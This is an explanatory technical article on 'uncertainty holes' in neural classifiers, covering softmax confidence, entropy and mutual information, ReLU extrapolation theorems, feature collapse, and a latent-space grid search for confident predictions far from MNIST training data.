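# Uncertainty holes in neural classifiers: finding confident predictions far from the training data with a latent-space grid

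## Confidence, uncertainty and what counts as a hole

A neural classifier is a network that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. These probabilities always add up to one, so a network trained on handwritten digits will still spread the probability over the ten digits when the input is noise or a photograph of a dog, and it may put nearly all of it on one digit. To catch such cases, researchers also compute an uncertainty measure, a number that should be higher for inputs unlike the training data, so that a person can step in. An *uncertainty hole* is a region of inputs unlike the training data where this number is low and the classifier is confident.

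The idea goes back to two papers from the University of Oxford. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and examined its behaviour on artificial images. The network classified one of these, a meaningless smear, as a 2 with high confidence. It used MC dropout, a technique (explained below) that should have signalled high uncertainty on this sort of image. Smith and Gal described "holes" in the network's uncertainty. A few months later, in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) searched systematically over an evenly spaced grid of artificial images and compared dropout with a much more exact method.

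### Softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one score $z_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y=c\mid x,w)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $x$ is the input and $w$ is all the network's weights. *Confidence* means the highest of these probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives each class 0.5, a gap of 4.6 gives the leading class 0.99, and a gap of 20 gives it a probability about two billionths below 1. Gal and Smith use a threshold of 0.9 for a confident prediction.

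The word "confidence" can mislead, because a softmax output can be high even where the training data don't determine the answer. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) illustrated this in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* with a sketch of a two-class problem. A single fitted function, extended far beyond the training data and passed through the softmax, gives a distant point a probability of 1. But many other functions would have fitted the same data, and their values at that point differ widely. Averaging over these functions gives a much less confident prediction.

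### Where several predictions come from

A *Bayesian neural network* makes that averaging explicit. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights and uses the training data $\mathcal D$ to update it to a posterior distribution, which gives more weight to settings that explain the data well. The prediction is an average over the posterior, which in practice means an average over $T$ sampled sets of weights:

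$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}p(y\mid x,w_i)$$

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a practical network, so a lot depends on how one obtains the samples $w_i$.

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) draws samples by simulating a particle that slides over the surface of the posterior density. If it runs for long enough, the samples come from the true posterior, which is why Gal and Smith use it as their reference. But HMC needs an extreme amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 of Google's specialised TPU chips.

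*MC dropout* is an alternative that takes less computation. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each step to prevent overfitting. Practitioners normally switch it off when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, passing the same input through the network many times and averaging the results. They showed that this approximates Bayesian inference. The method works on any network trained with dropout, without changing the network.

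An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed ensembles as a non-Bayesian way to estimate uncertainty. Five members are common, according to Gillis and Trappenberg's survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), and the computation required grows in proportion to the number of members. A deterministic ensemble is made up of *deterministic networks*, each with one fixed set of weights and no randomness at prediction time. Smith and Gal also tried a dropout ensemble, which pools all the random passes from several separately trained dropout networks.

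### Entropy and mutual information

Write $p_i$ for the $i$-th sampled prediction and $\bar p$ for the average of all $T$ of them. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, the entropy of the averaged prediction is

$$H[\bar p]=-\sum_c \bar p_c\log_2\bar p_c$$

This is the *predictive entropy*, the total uncertainty. It is 0 when all the probability sits on one class and reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely: 1 bit for two classes, about 3.32 bits for ten. The *expected entropy* is the average of the entropies of the separate predictions, and *mutual information* (MI) is the difference between the two:

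$$\mathrm{MI}=H[\bar p]-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}H[p_i]$$

MI measures how much the sampled models' predictions for $x$ differ. Equivalently, it is how much we would expect to learn about the weights from the correct label of $x$. If every plausible set of weights gives the same prediction, knowing the label would not help us choose between them.

These quantities distinguish two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. The best prediction for a fair coin is half and half no matter how many tosses one has seen, and some handwritten digits could be a 1 or a 7. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Expected entropy measures the aleatoric part and MI measures the epistemic part. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either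 kind depending on the chosen model class and input features.

The measures can differ. For example, suppose there are two classes, A and B, and four sampled models each assign a probability to A.

| Four probabilities of A | Average | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

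All four models should predict 0.5 for an ambiguous digit, which could be either class. When two models predict 1 and two predict 0, each prediction is certain but they contradict each other. The average is still 0.5, so predictive entropy is the same in both cases, but MI rises from 0 to 1 bit. Such disagreement is desirable far from the training data.

When four models all predict 0.99, each prediction is confident and all four agree. This is the right behaviour for a clearly written digit, but for a smear it is a hole. Only the input's distance from the training data distinguishes the two cases, because the predictions are the same in both. If just one prediction differed, at 0.01, predictive entropy would rise to 0.82 bits and MI to 0.74, which would be enough to flag the input.

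MI also has a weakness. It stays low when models disagree but none of them is certain, as Gillis and Trappenberg describe in their review of its critics. For example, predictions of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 favour opposite classes, yet their MI is only 0.03 bits. This is a defect in a measure of disagreement, but it does not create a hole in the sense used here, because the averaged prediction is 0.5, which is not confident.

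### Why low mutual information is not enough

Entropy is never negative. MI is predictive entropy minus an average of entropies, so it can never exceed predictive entropy. It cannot fall below zero either, because averaging several distributions never yields less entropy than the distributions have on average. Hence

$$0\le \mathrm{MI}\le H[\bar p]$$

High confidence limits predictive entropy. With ten classes, predictive entropy can be as high as 3.32 bits, but it is at most 0.79 bits at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.11 bits at 0.99. MI cannot exceed predictive entropy, so the same limits apply to it. Smith and Gal point out that an attacker who raises the probability of one class also lowers the entropy and MI.

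Low MI does not imply high confidence. Four predictions of 0.5, for example, have an MI of zero but no confidence. Smith and Gal found the same thing in real networks, where large regions far from the MNIST data had low MI but high predictive entropy. Those regions are not holes, since anyone who checks the entropy can see that the predictions are uncertain. In describing their search, Gal and Smith treat distant points with low MI as points on which the model is confident. This does not follow, so a search for holes has to check confidence separately.

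A deterministic network makes one prediction per input, which is also its average prediction, so its predictive entropy equals its expected entropy and its MI is always zero. Its MI therefore carries no information, and a map of it would show a single hole covering the whole map, including the training data. One can instead use the entropy of the network's single prediction, or put the network in an ensemble and measure the disagreement between members.

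So a hole must be far from the training data and have both high confidence and low measured uncertainty. When the uncertainty measure is predictive entropy or MI, and comes from the same averaged prediction as the confidence, high confidence already implies low uncertainty. For other kinds of measure, such as a score based on the distance to known examples, low uncertainty is a separate requirement. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) uses a similar phrase for something different, a collapse of epistemic uncertainty in large models.

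### Measuring distance with an autoencoder

"Far from the training data" is the least precise part of the definition. Smith and Gal note that counting differences pixel by pixel is a poor measure of what people see as similar. For example, a digit moved sideways by a few pixels is still the same digit. They instead used an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses each image into a short code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. The space of codes is the *latent space*. If each code has only two numbers, one can draw the latent space on a page, mark where every training image falls, and decode any point between or beyond them.

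The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that the codes in an ordinary autoencoder can collapse into isolated clusters, and that a point from the empty space between them decodes into something meaningless. The *variational autoencoder*, which Smith and Gal used, counters this with a training penalty that pulls the codes towards the centre and makes the clusters overlap. Points between two clusters then tend to decode into plausible intermediate shapes. Points well outside the occupied area can still decode into nonsense, which is useful for finding holes. A *garbage image* looks like nothing in the training data but still receives a confident classification, and a hole is a whole region that yields such images.

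### Two other kinds of overconfidence

Holes are easy to confuse with adversarial perturbations. Gal and Smith's definition of an adversarial example includes both an input far from the training data that the model still classifies with high probability, and an input $x+\eta$, where the model classifies $x$ with high probability but adding the small perturbation $\eta$ gives a high probability for a different class. A person typically still sees the original object in a perturbed image, so the network's answer is wrong, whereas a smear has no correct class and the only acceptable prediction is one with low confidence. The two problems may share a cause. Smith and Gal hypothesized that perturbed images also lie off the surface that natural images occupy in image space, and they suspected that attacks on dropout networks exploit the same gaps in uncertainty. Still, a network could resist every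 small change to a real digit and have holes elsewhere.

Miscalibration concerns ordinary inputs. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on about 90% of the test images to which it gives 90% confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration was getting worse even as classification errors became rarer, and recommended temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. Gillis and Trappenberg report that newer networks are often better calibrated without any correction. But calibration is an average over the test images, so a hole that contains none of them does not affect the result. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier evidence that calibration deteriorates once the inputs shift away from the training distribution. Temperature scaling gives little protection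 on such inputs. If the leading score in a two-class problem is ahead by 20, dividing the scores by 2 leaves a gap of 10, and the confidence is still 0.99995.

### Fooling images

Researchers knew that neural networks can classify meaningless images with high confidence before anyone mapped where this happens. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly mutates a population of images and keeps each new one that beats the network's highest confidence so far for some class. For a network trained on MNIST, median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations on images that look like television static. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, were harder to fool with static, and median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations. With images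 built from regular patterns, the median for the same networks was 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

The weakness persists in later networks. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiments in *SPOOF* with a larger budget of 50,000 queries per class. The median confidence for evolved static was 79.5% on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 99.5% on ViT-B/16, a transformer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether images evolved to fool one network would fool another that differed only in its random starting weights. On MNIST, both networks gave 27% of the images the same label with more than 99% confidence. Ensembles can miss such images because they rely on disagreement between their members to detect uncertainty.

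Fooling images are found by searching directly for inputs that a network classifies with high confidence. They show that a network can be confident about meaningless images, but not how much of the input space such images fill. The 2014 experiments also measured confidence only by the networks' output probabilities. Smith and Gal asked whether measures designed to expose this kind of overconfidence would fail on such images too, and over how wide an area. Nguyen and colleagues offered a tentative explanation for the overconfidence. A classifier learns boundaries that divide the entire input space among the classes, and in a space with many dimensions, the region assigned to a class may be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. An image can then lie deep inside the region for 2s, far from any boundary, and look nothing like a 2.

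## Why a trained classifier can be confident where it has no data

To train a classifier, one adjusts its weights until a single number, the loss, is as small as possible. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss

$$L(w)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$$

where $x_i$ is a training image and $y_i$ its label. The sum has one term for each of the $N$ training images and nothing else. Two networks that give the same probabilities on all of these images therefore have the same loss, even if one of them gives a smear a 0.99 probability of being a 2 and the other gives every digit 0.1.

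Minimising the loss also pushes the network towards large scores. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, doubling all its scores widens the gaps between them and lowers the loss further. The loss has no term that rewards low confidence away from the training images. Practitioners often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but it restrains the scores everywhere rather than specifically where data are missing.

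A classifier's outputs far from the training data depend on the architecture, the random starting weights and the course of training. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) compares 100 small networks trained with different random seeds, and their predictions vary where there are no training data. Such predictions are often confident partly because of the kind of function a network computes, not because of random variation.

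### Linear regions and the ray argument

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type of classifier, become almost certain of some class when the input moves far enough in nearly any direction. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0,2x-4)$ outputs 0 below $x=2$ and $2x-4$ above it.

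Suppose we fix which units are on and which are off. Every layer is then just a set of weighted sums plus constants, and a chain of such layers collapses into a single one. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a *linear region*, and within region $l$ the class scores are

$$f(x)=V^{l}x+a^{l}$$

where the matrix $V^l$ has one row $v_k$ for each class $k$, and $a^l$ holds one constant for each class. Convolutions, pooling and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) all preserve this structure. A network with $M$ hidden units has at most $2^M$ on-off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is also convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

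Multiplying all the pixel values of any image $x$ by a factor $\alpha$ gives the image $\alpha x$. As $\alpha$ grows from 0, $\alpha x$ moves along a ray from the origin, which is the all-black image. Each region is convex, so if it contains two points on the ray, it also contains every point between them. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

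In that last region the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the pixels of $x$ with the weights in row $v_k$. Each score changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. If class $k$ has the highest rate, its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}e^{-\alpha\langle v_k-v_j,\,x\rangle+a_j-a_k}}$$

Every exponent in the sum falls without limit, so the sum goes to 0 and the probability goes to 1.

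This is Theorem 3.1 of the paper. Suppose that no region's matrix $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every $x$ and every $\epsilon>0$, there are a factor $\alpha>0$ and a class $k$ such that the network gives $k$ a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ at $\alpha x$. This probability tends to 1 as $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

The condition rules out identical rows because, if the two leading classes had the same row, the gap between their scores would stay constant along the ray and the confidence could stay at 0.5 at any distance. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that this happens in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. They add that nobody knows how to train a network to have identical rows, which would be a way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. "Almost every" allows for directions in which two different rows give exactly the same rate, since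 these directions have zero volume.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and the score of A minus the score of B is $0.3a-1$ at distance $a$ along a ray.

| Distance $a$ | Score gap | Leading class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | B | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | A | 0.62 |
| 20 | 5 | A | 0.993 |
| 50 | 14 | A | above 0.99999 |

Confidence first falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 3.3, where A overtakes B, and then climbs towards 1. The theorem applies only far along the ray. It doesn't determine confidence at moderate distances, where the ray may also cross many regions in which a real network has different slopes.

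Temperature scaling moves the effect farther out but doesn't remove it. Dividing the scores by 2 turns the gap into $(0.3a-1)/2$, so the confidence reaches 0.993 at a distance of about 37 instead of 20. Dividing by 10 increases that distance to 170. The gap still grows without limit for any fixed divisor. Having the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low doesn't help either, because its confidence is high that far out.

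The ray can start at any point, not just the origin. It still ends in a single region, and if one class's score grows fastest in that direction, that class eventually dominates the prediction. This matters most for inputs without a natural upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to a network that predicts a disease score from a brain scan and the time, which can exceed any value in the training data.

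### Does training or a different activation change this?

The linear regions show what a ReLU network can represent, but not how quickly a trained one reaches its final straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that ReLU networks with many more weights than they need, trained by gradient descent, converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin.

Many current networks, including most transformers, use smoother activation functions than ReLU. A common one is GELU, which is almost linear for large positive inputs and almost zero for large negative ones. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted a GELU network with 64 hidden units to $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and its output grew on both sides of that range. Where some units were flat, others with input weights of the opposite sign kept growing. At $x=200$ and $x=-200$ the network's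 outputs were about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value is 40,000. They saw growth on both sides in 14 of 15 networks of various widths. If outputs like these were class scores, the softmax would turn their growth into near-certainty, as it does with ReLU.

The output of a network of sigmoid units levels off instead, because each unit levels off for large positive and negative inputs. In the same test, the output plateaued near 20 and 23. With bounded scores, confidence cannot reach 1, but it can still be very high.

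### Radial basis function networks

The softmax alone does not cause the problem. Hein and colleagues show this with an older type of classifier, the radial basis function (RBF) network, which has the same softmax and the same loss. Its score for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N}c_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

Each training image $x_l$ contributes a bump centred on itself. The weight $c_{kl}$ sets the bump's height, and the width parameter $\gamma$ sets how fast it fades. Far from all the training images, every bump is close to 0, so the scores are nearly equal and the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$.

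Theorem 3.2 puts a number on "far". Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training image. For any two classes, add up the differences between their weights over all the training images, ignoring signs, and let $C$ be the largest such total. The scores of two classes then differ by at most $Ce^{-\gamma r^2}$, and every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ whenever

$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{C}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)}$$

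With $\gamma=1$, $C=100$, ten classes and $\epsilon=0.01$, the inner logarithm is $\ln 1.1\approx0.095$. Dividing 100 by this gives about 1,049, whose logarithm is about 6.96. The square root of that gives a distance of about 2.6, beyond which every digit has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Raising the weight constant $C$ to 10,000 increases the distance only to 3.4, because the bumps fade so fast.

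So an RBF network has no holes beyond a distance one can calculate in advance. But the guarantee uses pixel-by-pixel distance, so a digit moved sideways may count as far from the training data. Hein and colleagues describe finding a similar guarantee for neural networks as a very important open problem.

### Images have bounded pixels

The theorem on ReLU networks requires inputs that can grow without bound, but the pixel values of an image lie between 0 and 1. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so no valid image is further than 28 from the all-black one in Euclidean distance, and scaling up a digit that already contains white pixels takes it out of the valid range. Decoded images also stay within this range, so the theorem does not by itself explain why a classifier would be confident about a decoded smear.

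Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that the obvious way to make an outlier in a two-dimensional sketch of a classifier is to magnify a training point, which makes a ReLU network more confident. But images, text and audio have bounded ranges, so they point out that a magnified input is easy to catch by checking its values. They also doubt that a digit with magnified pixels should count as unfamiliar.

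Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains inside the valid range. They took 10,000 images of uniform random noise and found the smallest factor by which each had to be multiplied for the network's confidence to reach 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 and 9.9 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then brought the scaled images back into the valid range by setting every value above 1 to 1. The networks still had a confidence above 95% on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images.

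These are valid images, but they no longer lie on the ray, so the theorem does not cover them. At a factor of 28.1, only about 4% of the values in a uniform noise image stay below 1 and the rest become fully bright, so the images that the SVHN network was confident about were almost blank.

### Feature collapse

*Feature collapse* is one mechanism that can produce holes inside the valid range. The last layer of a classifier receives only a list of numbers, the *features*, which the earlier layers compute from the image. If a smear and a clearly written 2 have the same features, they get the same scores, confidence and entropy, and no measure computed from the features can distinguish them.

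To recognize a 2 in many handwritings, a network has to ignore slant, thickness and position, so it learns to map different images to similar features. From the training examples, it can learn which differences to ignore among digits, but not which differences distinguish digits from everything else. It may therefore map an image that isn't a digit to features like those of a digit, and classify it confidently. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, credit this idea to van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020).

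Suppose, for example, that one feature measures the total ink in the upper half of the image and another the total ink in the lower half. Any rearrangement of the ink within each half leaves both features unchanged, and most rearrangements look like nothing at all. Real features are far more discriminating, but a network that reduces 784 pixels to 64 features still has to map many images to the same point. To exclude collapse one would need a constant $K_1>0$ such that

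$$\lVert\psi(x_1)-\psi(x_2)\rVert\ge K_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

for all pairs of images, where $\psi(x)$ stands for the features of $x$. Ordinary training does not enforce this.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem. It divides the information in an input into class features and domain features, which show what kind of data the input is. If all the training data come from one domain, the domain features do not help predict the label. The paper proves that, in this case, a representation that keeps everything relevant to the label and otherwise compresses the input as far as possible contains no information about the domain. For example, a digit classifier with such a representation would keep the features that distinguish a 2 from a 7 but discard those that distinguish a digit from a shoe. The proof assumes that the class and domain features are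 independent and that the compression is optimal, which is only roughly true of trained networks.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits with extra ambiguous digits mixed in, and showed it images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. The density of training images in feature space did not separate the clothing from the digits, which is consistent with feature collapse. The entropy of the network's predictions for clothing ranged from low to high. Low entropy here indicates an uncertainty hole, because the network is confident about an image unlike those it was trained on.

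A valid image can also get a confident classification without collapse if its features are unlike those of any training image but lie on one class's side of the boundary, further from it than the training images' features. The ray argument applies to these features because their values can grow large even if pixel values cannot.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each mechanism contributes. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. They scored each uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect measure 100%. Entropy averaged 88.4%, and a measure based on the density of training images in feature space averaged 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point difference mainly to extrapolation,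 because density can detect images whose features lie beyond those of the training images. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points, up to a perfect score, to overlapping features, which neither measure can detect.

On MNIST the order was reversed, with 3.2 points for extrapolation and 0.5 for overlap. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 2.0 for extrapolation and 17.5 for overlap. Any error in the density model also counts as overlap. The unfamiliar images were clothing and photographs, which resemble digits much less than decoded smears do. The MNIST result is still a reason not to assume that every hole in a digit classifier comes from collapsed features.

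### Reversion to the average prediction

Despite these reasons for overconfidence, measurements often show that networks are less confident on inputs unlike their training data. Pearce and colleagues point out that the confidence of an ordinary network detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed a general pattern. As high-dimensional inputs become less like the training data, the predictions tend towards one constant. This constant is close to the best prediction one could make without looking at the input:

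$$f^*=\arg\min_f\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(f,y_i)$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss for a single example. With cross-entropy, $f^*$ gives each class its share of the training labels. For ten equally common digits that is 0.1 each, which is the highest possible entropy and the opposite of a hole.

They tested this on eight image and text datasets, using convolutional networks and transformers, and three loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions usually came to the constant. For example, as they rotated images of the digit 6 further, the average prediction moved towards equal probabilities.

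In their explanation, the features of an unfamiliar image shrink as they pass through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant called a bias. In a trained network, the weight matrices respond mainly to the few directions in which the training features lie. The features of an unfamiliar image point partly in other directions, so each multiplication shrinks them further. By the end little of the image is left, and the biases determine the output. Kang and colleagues checked this by setting the features in a late layer to zero, and the output came close to $f^*$. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) suggests that the biases encode the average answer because they drive networks to learn it at the start of training, before anything specific to the input.

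Networks trained without class labels also produce smaller features for unfamiliar images. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 produced slightly smaller features for new CIFAR-10 photographs than for the training photographs, and much smaller features for CIFAR-100 photographs.

Reversion protects against holes only if the average answer is uncertain. Suppose 95% of the training images in a two-class screening task show healthy patients. A network that reverts completely would then create a hole, because it would give every unfamiliar image a 0.95 probability of being healthy, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits.

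For some inputs, predictions do not revert. Kang and colleagues perturbed MNIST digits with a standard adversarial attack and found that the features became larger and the predictions moved away from the average. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces given to a network that estimates age. They suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages for noisier faces. When they blurred the same faces, the predictions did revert. Whether predictions revert depends on whether the change resembles something the network has learned to detect.

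### Normalisation layers and attention

The original theorem covers networks without layer normalisation, which is now standard in transformers. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the numbers in a layer and divides the results by the numbers' standard deviation. Multiplying the input by a large factor increases the numbers in the first layer by roughly the same factor, and the division cancels this increase. The output therefore approaches a limit along a ray instead of growing.

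*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output below a fixed bound for every possible input. Without one, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. The paper also shows that this result depends on training, since some weights fit the data perfectly and still give unlimited outputs despite the normalisation.

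Normalisation just before a transformer's output layer limits the output. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, show that normalisation inside the blocks is not enough by itself, because residual connections carry unnormalised values past it. They trained small transformers to continue polynomials from examples. Outside the training range, the outputs stopped following the true curve and stuck at fixed values.

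Both papers study regression, but a classifier can still be very confident when its outputs are limited. Naim and colleagues show that the normalised features have a length of at most $\sqrt d$ when the layer has $d$ units and no extra scaling or offset. Their transformers have 256 units, so the maximum length is 16. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their scores can still differ by 16, which gives a confidence of 0.9999999. Normalisation removes the guarantee that confidence goes to 1 at infinity, but it does not prevent holes.

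Attention, the operation by which a transformer takes a weighted average over its context, can also push predictions towards a constant. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses models for tabular data that receive the labelled examples together with the new case. If the new case is so far from the examples that none stands out, the model weights them all roughly equally, and every such case gets the same prediction. The paper presents this as the limit of a trend, not as an experimental result. Naim and colleagues instead observed that attention in their transformers sometimes concentrated on a few examples when the data shifted. Which of these happens probably depends on the model and the shift.

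### How both tendencies can hold

Rocha and colleagues reconcile growth and reversion by assigning them to different settings. Growth occurs in networks with low-dimensional inputs, unlimited outputs and no normalisation, and reversion occurs where high-dimensional inputs, normalisation or the softmax limit the outputs. This accounts for many of the experiments, but a classifier doesn't fit neatly into either setting, because its probabilities cannot exceed 1 while the gaps between the scores used to compute them can keep growing.

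A simplified formula from Pearce and colleagues is more useful here. They assume that the weight vectors of the $K$ classes have length 1 and point away from each other as evenly as possible, which is roughly what they find in trained networks. The confidence is then

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\lVert z\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+\cos\theta\right)}}$$

Here $\lVert z\rVert$ is the length of the feature vector, which reflects how strongly the image contains the features of the training classes. The angle between that vector and the weight vector of the nearest class is $\theta$, so $\cos\theta$ is close to 1 when the combination of features is familiar.

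With ten classes, a feature length of 10 and a perfect match ($\cos\theta=1$), the confidence is 0.9999. If the features shrink to a length of 2 with the match still perfect, it falls to 0.51, which is the reversion that Kang and colleagues describe. If the length stays at 10 but the match weakens to $\cos\theta=0.3$, the confidence is 0.87. Doubling the length to 20 with the same weak match raises it to 0.998. Strong features can therefore produce high confidence even when their combination is unfamiliar, and scaling up an image is only one way to get them.

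Average confidence falls on unfamiliar images because most of them have weak features, but the average doesn't show that some have strong features and still get high confidence. In the experiments of Hein and colleagues, an ordinarily trained MNIST network had an average confidence of 0.991 on digits and 0.654 on clothing. Yet at a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the digits, the network also accepted 12.1% of the clothing.

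They also measured confidence on noise images, which they made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and restoring the contrast. Starting from each noise image, they searched for a nearby image that the network classified with higher confidence, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. The table gives average confidence for four ordinarily trained networks.

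| Training data | Test images | Noise | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

On MNIST, almost none of the noise images passed the confidence threshold that accepts 95% of digits. But the search found images close to them that the network classified with a confidence of almost exactly 1, and these looked no more like digits than the noise did. The CIFAR-10 network was fairly confident on noise even before the search, so confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar images but does not always do so. Hein and colleagues devised training methods that lower confidence on such noise.

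Random sampling would seldom find these places. Pearce and colleagues reduced MNIST to black-and-white images of 9 by 9 pixels and tested about 100 million random images out of the $2^{81}$ possible. The images with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but contained traces of that digit. They take this as evidence that a network filters out inputs that lack the features of its classes. But the sample covers only about one in $10^{16}$ of the possible images, and almost all random patterns are static, without the connected strokes that a digit classifier responds to.

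Decoded images are a harder test than static. A decoder trained on digits learns to produce strokes and curves, and its failed images tend to consist of them too. These images may well activate a classifier's digit features strongly in combinations that match no digit, which is when the formula gives high confidence for a meaningless image.

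## Drawing the map and picking out the holes

A decoder can produce any number of meaningless images made of strokes, each from a known position in latent space. Gal and Smith used such a decoder to search for holes in a dropout network trained on MNIST. They laid an evenly spaced grid over a two-dimensional latent space and measured the network's uncertainty on the image decoded from each grid point. They then sorted the points by distance from the nearest training image and picked the farthest ones with low MI. The search uses only the network's predictions, not its weights or gradients, so an outsider with a collection of digit images could carry it out.

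The pseudocode below follows the same steps, except that it selects points by confidence instead of MI. It also computes the hole rate, a summary statistic.

```
vae   = train_vae(train_images, latent_dim = 2)
codes = vae.encode_mean(train_images)

low, high = min(codes), max(codes)        # on each axis
margin    = (high - low) / 2
grid      = evenly_spaced(low - margin, high + margin, 50 x 50)

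for z in grid:
    image = match_pixels(vae.decode(z))
    p     = [classifier(image, dropout = on) for 20 passes]
    confidence[z] = max(mean(p))
    entropy[z]    = H(mean(p))
    mi[z]         = entropy[z] - mean(H(p_i) for p_i in p)
    distance[z]   = min(length(z - c) for c in codes)

far       = [z in grid if distance[z] > far_cutoff]
holes     = [z in far if confidence[z] > confidence_cutoff]
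hole_rate = count(holes) / count(far)
inspect(holes, farthest first)
```

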